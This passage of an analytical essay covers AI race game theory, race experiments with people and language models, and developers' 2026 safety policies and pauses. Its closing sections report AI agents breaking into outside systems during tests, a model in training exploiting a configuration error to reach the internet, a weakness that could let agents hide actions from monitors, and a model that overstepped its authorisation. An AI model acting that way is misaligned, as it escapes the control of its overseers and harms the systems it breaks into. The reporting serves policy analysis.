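So far the firms have responded only to their current positions, but they can also respond to what a rival did earlier. For example, each firm could pace until one of them races, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

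Firms that base their choices on past behaviour can also sustain a more dangerous form of cooperation. With a hazard of 6% and the other figures above, there is an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would from safe pacing, apparently by taking turns at risky development. Cooperation that benefits the firms therefore does not always help avoid a disaster.

The shared danger limits how bad an equilibrium can be. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster that would ruin them both, so no equilibrium can be so dangerous that a firm expects less. Fudenberg and Koh use this minimum to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date, assuming that safety advances at more than half of full speed and that r exceeds α.

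They also prove that at low hazards every equilibrium starting from a tie at the threshold is a permanent race, but the proof assumes that firms care very little about the future. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 130% a year for the proof to apply. Few companies are that impatient, so patterns other than a permanent race remain possible at low hazards, although permanent pacing is not possible.

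### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy. His two players each decide when to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the player that deployed it gets a share 1 − S of its value and the other player gets S. If it is unsafe, each loses D. The payoffs are therefore:

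- for the player that deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The expected loss (1 − π)D is in both payoffs, so it cancels. If S is below one half, what remains is

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100. A player deploys once V passes 12.5, but deployment isn't worth its expected cost to that player until V reaches 37.5, or worth the expected cost to both players until V reaches 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 262.5, but a player still deploys once V passes 12.5, so the worse disaster doesn't deter early deployment.

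The chance of disaster still has some effect on a player's decision to deploy, because an unsafe AI brings no prize. If π, the chance that the AI is safe, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize value at which a player deploys doubles from 12.5 to 25. This higher threshold offers little protection when the prize is enormous compared with the cost of deployment, and Tan expects that even serious accidents would not slow a winner-takes-all race.

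The algebra is correct, but everything depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. He leaves out the possibility that neither deploys yet. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nothing happens and both get 0. With S = 0, a player now deploys when

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

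When q = 1, this is Tan's result, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. A one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back (q = 0.9) is enough to make it matter. A player then deploys at 15 if D is 100 and at 37.5 if D is 1,000.

Tan defends his assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's formulas also omit part of the value of waiting, which he leaves to later research. He assumes that more time makes AI safer but compares payoffs only at a single moment.

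Tan also describes cases in which D does not cancel. In a nuclear standoff, a side that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. D also matters when the players disagree about whose AI is safer, but then it can make them hurry. A developer that thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% gains 0.1 × D by deploying first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". With D = 100, this premium covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy an AI of almost any value.

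A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys can restore deterrence. It would need to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to make that player take account of both players' losses, and Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit that large. He thinks smaller deposits could still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. Sharing the prize is another remedy. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the AI's value would remove the suicide region.

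### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues keep the single choice of the 2013 model but allow a disaster to be worse than defeat. Each of two states either pauses to make its AI completely safe or races. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both get −C. In the 2013 model, C is in effect 0.

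In one example, two states are equally strong, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and luck plays a small role (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing against a pausing rival is therefore better than pausing when C is below about 1.6.

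If its rival races, a state will pause only if C is above 8.9. Pausing then cuts the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival usually wins anyway, and it cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. A state gets most of the benefit of a pause when its rival pauses too.

These cutoffs separate three of the paper's four strategic worlds. In "Preemption", the two states always end up racing. In "Trust", they might both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Safe Harmony", each state does best by pausing, whatever the other does. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states.

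| Winner's advantage and luck | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck decides which state wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always wins.

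The fourth world, "Subversion", arises when one state is ahead. If its lead is 0.2, slightly more than a laggard can gain by racing, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning when both pause and a 38% chance when it races and the leader pauses. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard races as long as C is below 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

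A lead can also help rivals pause. At C = 5, two equal states need to trust each other before they will pause. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses even without that trust, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

These calculations use 15% for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, but there is no obvious reason why the two should be equal. A state that could gain the same speed with less danger would be harder to persuade to pause.

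Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would bring states closer to the conditions under which they pause. They cite warnings from AI researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fair evidence that more people worry about AI, but it's weak evidence about C, because C measures the fear of disaster relative to the benefit of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more over the same years.

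### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence by starting from the beliefs of the race's supporters. They presumably believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive.

A superintelligence that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. It would have to improve extremely quickly to give one state an advantage before the others caught up, and rapid improvement would also make it hardest to control. Rivals that understood the stakes would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the state avoided an attack and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the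 same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

This is why Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each state 10 and a race gives each 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their explanation.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They infer that even very imperfect monitoring of an agreement could be good enough.

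Another example suggests that a country would need much more confidence in its rival's restraint before holding back. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than human extinction. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not go ahead.

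The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to be the only one that holds back. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0 in the table of payoffs, a state needs to be 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If a race is also terrible, at −90 for each side, the state needs to be only 56% sure. The belief that superintelligence brings total dominance makes holding back alone look disastrous, so the argument works only if a race is almost as disastrous.

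Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think a race would be dangerous. But they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and which of their examples is closer to the truth may depend on that likelihood. They also want their argument to hold for a state that cares only about its own survival. A state that thought like the physicist Arthur Compton would be easier to persuade. Discussing the fear that an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk the end of mankind.

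### A reward for waiting

Waiting is more attractive if it leads to a safer way of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that learn more about a technology over time, and a state that masters it completely can deploy it without risk. Each state's payoff falls by 1 if there is a disaster and by e, the level of enmity between the states, if its rival wins.

Suppose two equal states could each make a cautious attempt now, with a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of changing nothing. If both wait until the technology is safe, each expects to win half the time, so with enmity e the expected loss from waiting is e/2. An attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race and removing that loss, which is worth 0.5 × e/2, but the risk of disaster adds an expected loss of 0.05. Waiting is therefore better when e is below 0.2, as long as bolder attempts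 are too dangerous to be tempting.

Greater danger can also make the states hold back in stages. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe calculate a case with an enmity of 0.3. If each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, the leader and the laggard both use the most powerful version they have. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off. Above 20%, the leader can too, although both make cautious attempts if the laggard catches up. These are the safest equilibria available, and less careful states might not reach them.

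Shared danger also gives the leader a reason to hurry, since winning now prevents the rival from causing a disaster later. This motive resembles Tan's saviour premium, but it doesn't require the leader to think itself safer than its rival. The motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, though the main results remain much the same.

Luck also encourages caution by reducing how much a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck halves that gain, two states that know nothing about their capabilities choose twice the safety level they would in the 2013 model. With µ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the safety level rises from 25% to 50%.

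### Does it help to see what a rival is doing?

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. They then add a delay during which a firm can hide a new model before deploying it. If a firm secretly sprints while its rival paces itself, it builds a lead that the rival can't erase by responding later.

The more dangerous racing is, the longer pacing can last without rivals detecting a firm that races. With the earlier figures and a hazard of 10%, pacing can last if the detection delay is no longer than about four years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit is about eight months. Above 15%, pacing can last whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that is never caught. A mutual race is also an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI firms so that rivals learn about internal progress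 sooner.

This appears to conflict with the 2013 model, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. The results differ because teams in that model learn how strong a rival is and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that pace learn what a rival has just done and can respond to it. An inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping to the agreed pace might therefore make both sides safer, while a public ranking of who is ahead might make them more reckless. In practice, it may be hard to confirm a rival's pace without also revealing who is ahead.

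Tan expects monitoring to work best early. If reliable inspectors report that a rival is years from deployment, the leader has time to work on safety. But a laggard that learns from inspectors that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn that shared knowledge could also turn a state too weak to compete into one strong enough to gamble, even though a tie may calm two bitter enemies. They suspect that more competitors would raise the risk further.

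States may refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets useful to an enemy. Katzke and Futerman think this would be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could see from outside. They concede that this advantage would shrink if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power.

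### What happens after one side holds back

The main versions of these models all assume that a disaster would harm both sides. They differ in what the rivals can see and in whether a side that holds back can change its mind.

| Model | Who bears the disaster | What a rival can see | Can restraint be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms | Capability, immediately or after a delay | Yes, at any time |
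| Tan | Both players | Nothing it can respond to before deployment | No; one player deploys and the other comes second |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both states | Relative strength, but not the other's choice | No; each state chooses once |
| Katzke and Futerman | Both states | Some violations of an agreement | Yes, if a state detects a violation |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Both states | Technical knowledge in each period | Yes, until the race ends |
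| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both states | Strength in some versions, but not the other's choice | No; each state chooses once |

Rivals can hold back even if they choose only once. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states make a single choice and can still both pause, because the model includes an outcome in which neither races. Tan's model leaves out that outcome, and his players rush to deploy even when D is enormous. Seeing and responding to a rival matters most when the danger is moderate and neither side would hold back unless it expected the other to do the same.

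Slowing down first is less risky when a firm can reverse the decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again as soon as its rival breaks the pattern, so it loses little by trying. In an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart. When the danger is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't observe each other perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first.

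An AI developer could face either situation, depending on what it gives up. It can pause a training run and restart it next month if a rival cheats. If it dissolves the research team or gives up its data centres, it may need years to start competing again.

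## Do people and AI models take more risks when they fall behind?

The theory so far assumes players who calculate perfectly. To find out what actual players do, researchers have paid people to compete in a simplified AI race and have had language models play the same game. The rules are based on a simulation in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which the players hardly calculate at all.

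### A race in which players copy success

The study uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more instead of working out the best move. A hundred simulated developers race in pairs. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money, or ignores them and moves s times as fast. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A developer that ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability p, and one that ignores it half the time runs half that risk. This loss does not affect the rival's earnings.

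Suppose the prize is so large and so near that income along the way hardly matters, and count what each of two safe developers earns per round as 1. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner, so each earns s per round, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Joint safety is therefore better for both when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

To see which behaviour spreads, imagine that half the population is safe and half unsafe. A safe developer earns 1 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, which always beats it. An unsafe developer earns 2s(1 − p) against a safe rival, because it takes the whole prize, and s(1 − p) against an unsafe one. Safety spreads more easily only when 1 exceeds the sum of those two amounts, or

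p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two, unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. At a risk of 60%, for example, developers in an unsafe population earn 40% less than those in a safe one. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

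Below 33%, the developers do better when all of them are unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would then do harm. But they count only the developers' own earnings and treat finishing sooner as a gain. When the prize is distant, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for their earnings.

The simulation also lets any developer race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the developers in networks instead. They played unsafely much less often when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, but a regular grid made almost no difference. However, these networks had at least 100 developers, far more than the number of firms competing to build the most advanced AI.

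### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited participants online, paired them anonymously and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company. In each round, they chose between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. As in the earlier Deadlock example, Unsafe also paid more in every round.

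Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and a company's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind kept its smaller earnings no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

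Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, although a winner who chose it that often at the 90% maximum had an even chance of losing everything. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

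Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Unsafe play rose to 64%. The increase was significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that account for the pairing of players and their backgrounds. The groups were also quite different, with South Africans making up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% version but only 24 of the 105 in the 60% version.

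### What happened when players fell behind

The findings about rivalry come from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned. The clearest finding is that people tended to copy their opponent's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, depending on the regression. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, was 0.002 or lower. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the effect was weaker, and its p-value of 0.057 just missed the usual cutoff of 0.05.

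The evidence about falling behind is much weaker, and the paper's title claims more than the data can support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048 in a regression that included the player's first-round choice and 0.113 in one that left it out. In the same regressions, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that combines all these situations also suggests that leaders chose Unsafe more often.

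The effect of falling behind is hard to measure, partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead. People who habitually choose Unsafe end up in the lead, which could hide a real tendency to take more risks when behind. An experiment could separate habit from the effect of falling behind by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

The rules of the 90% version also complicate matters because they reward falling behind. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 6.8 units each. If one of them instead chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards, that player finishes half a step behind but escapes the risk of a setback and can expect 16.6 units, so it has little reason to catch up.

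When researchers explore their data by trying many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. A result that is significant at the 0.05 level only when one variable is included is worth testing in another experiment before it informs policy. The effect of the opponent's last move is more credible because it is larger, appears in every version of the main regression, and resembles the copying that experimenters often see in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But it is still only an association, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one.

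### Better evidence from other contests

The theory of the laggard's gamble describes long shots, but an Unsafe move in this race is certain to be faster. It also cannot close a gap if the rival chooses Unsafe too. Investment experiments come closer to the theory. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) summarises work by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014), who had people choose portfolios and told them how they ranked against others. People who were behind moved towards assets with a small chance of a large gain, like a lottery ticket, while those who were ahead moved towards assets that usually do a little better than average but occasionally do very badly.

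This is roughly what the theory predicts, although the leaders' choices still carried a small chance of a large loss.

Schwerter (2024) showed participants what a peer had earned, and those who saw higher earnings took more risk, according to *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024). Schwerter had fixed the peers' earnings in advance, so the participants' own risk-taking could not have created the gap. This makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of being behind than anything in the race experiment. Neither experiment gave participants a gamble that could ruin everybody.

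### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues gave the rules of the two-player race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model competed against itself, and the researchers compared its first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

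| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme policy, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This policy is also good for the pair, since the pair does better when both play unsafe than when both play safe only at the lowest of the three risks. But Opus 5 was racing a copy of itself, which is an unusually predictable rival, so these races do not show how it would treat an unfamiliar rival that chose Unsafe.

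An average can also hide very different behaviour. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves by computer and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three of them and all of Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its sequences matched none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often as it fell behind, from 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead to 30% in the middle and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84%, 85% and 87% of the time in those positions, so falling behind seems to have had little effect on it.

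Adding players did not steadily increase the danger:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Each combination of model, risk and number of players had only ten races. A larger group also changed the payments in each round and made the prompt longer, so any difference between group sizes might have come from those changes. These results are too weak to count against the prediction by Han and colleagues that unsafe behaviour spreads more easily when more teams compete.

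The description of the company's executive had a much larger effect than the number of players. Changing the description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested, a slightly different set from the previous seven. With some of the riskier descriptions, GPT-5-nano was more unsafe when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, which is that a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

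It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. It correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with letters could also change its later moves, although the game was the same. Pham and colleagues did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison. Those models are newer and may do better, but their moves alone do not prove that they understood the risks.

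### Simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have used military crises instead of commercial races. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) both test how language models handle nuclear decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 is publicly arming nuclear weapons, and level 10 is launching them. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins Alpha the game.

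The researchers tested nine models and varied only the language of the prompt, so earlier moves could not explain a difference in the tenth round. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would act in a simulation. Launching a strike in a simulation may be equally weak evidence of how the model would advise a real government.

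In this crisis, Beta cannot retaliate, so Alpha does not have to fear a disaster of its own. The experiment also does not compare winning countries with losing ones. Both limitations matter when asking whether a country that is behind will gamble. A better test would give both sides nuclear weapons and randomly choose which one is losing.

### From a private setback to a shared disaster

In the race experiments, a player's setback never harms its rival. Han and colleagues checked whether this matters by letting an unsafe developer's disaster destroy the rival's earnings too. When the prize is large and near, their two thresholds stay the same, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway. In the human experiment, for example, someone who always played Safe against an opponent who always played Unsafe would expect only 5.4 units, or about 11 pence. A disaster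 that kills people is different, because it can also kill those who lose the race.

The private setback probably makes unsafe play more attractive to laggards than it would be in a dangerous AI race. A player in the experiment who chooses Unsafe and still finishes behind risks nothing, whereas a real laggard that rushes to release an unsafe system might cause a disaster without ever taking the lead, and would suffer from it along with everyone else. The experiments also cannot show how people respond when a rival's recklessness endangers them. They might slow down, hoping the rival would do the same, or decide that their own caution was pointless.

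The stakes are another difference. The prize was £2, participants had two minutes for each decision, and they could see each other's earlier moves but could not talk. Somebody who gambles with £2 might be much more careful with a company or a country. But larger stakes also make losing worse, so it is hard to say whether they would make people more cautious overall. The tendency to follow a rival's last move seems the most likely to carry over, because it appears in other repeated games too, but a board of directors may not behave like one person at a computer.

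The results for language models would apply more directly if firms began letting them decide how fast to develop new systems. A firm's instructions might then matter more than its place in the race. Falling from first place to last raised unsafe play by 13 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 3 points for GPT-5.4-nano. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 51 points for GPT-5-nano and 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano.

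## What have AI developers and governments done under competitive pressure?

The players in these experiments risked small sums in games that researchers designed. AI companies make similar choices with far more at stake, and some have published policies on when they would delay a dangerous model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training. The pauses are better evidence than the policies of how companies will act, because a company gives up little by promising caution until it has to keep the promise.

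### Anthropic's promise depends on its lead

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a voluntary safety policy in September 2023. For more than two years it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

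Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it thought it likely would. Players in a stag hunt may likewise abandon caution because they expect others to, even if nobody has done so yet.

Anthropic had a reason besides rivalry to change its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute that studies AI governance. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force the company into expensive precautions or a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that one had.

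The new promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
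| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | No firm promise, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic added the point about considering other pauses in April 2026 and described it as mostly a clarification.

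Anthropic's firm promises apply when it has a comfortable lead or when its rivals are also being careful. The first case resembles the 2013 race model, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions without being overtaken. But theory predicts the most corner-cutting when a careless rival is close behind, and in that case Anthropic has kept the option to continue development.

The condition about every competitor may also be hard to meet. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about the precautions of each. It would have only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

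Still, a conditional promise has one advantage over an unconditional one. If a rival expects Anthropic to match its precautions, it has a reason to take some and let Anthropic see them, whereas it would gain nothing by being careful if it expected Anthropic to stop anyway.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Even so, critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

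OpenAI's clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, refusing the same help elsewhere may prevent few attacks. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, there is a 19% chance that at least one escapes, so a second risky system adds danger even when a rival has already built one. The clause covers AI self-improvement as well as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

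If every developer adopted this clause, none could be the first to use it, since each would need a rival whose safeguards were already worse. A developer that had made no such promise would have to weaken its safeguards first. The others could then weaken theirs, as long as each remained somewhat more careful than the least careful developer.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and that the company would add safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

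### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, for two weeks OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

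OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Its new monitoring alone required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. If a monitor reported a serious violation and staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the work.

Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

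OpenAI's new defences failed within weeks, when a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes.

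Outside reviewers were less sure that OpenAI had solved its problems. METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of AI systems, found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

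OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI cited the model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of its caution and admitted that its safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### Restraint, or the cost of an accident?

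If these pauses were restraint between rivals, a company would stop because it expected the others to stop, and start again if they carried on. If the pauses were a response to accidents, they should begin after an accident and end when the company had repaired the fault.

OpenAI's pauses, both of which followed a breach, fit the second pattern much better. In August it gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities as its reasons, without mentioning competitors, and in September it restarted once it had fixed the flaws its agents had found. A company might have legal or commercial reasons not to mention its rivals, but the timing also supports OpenAI's explanation.

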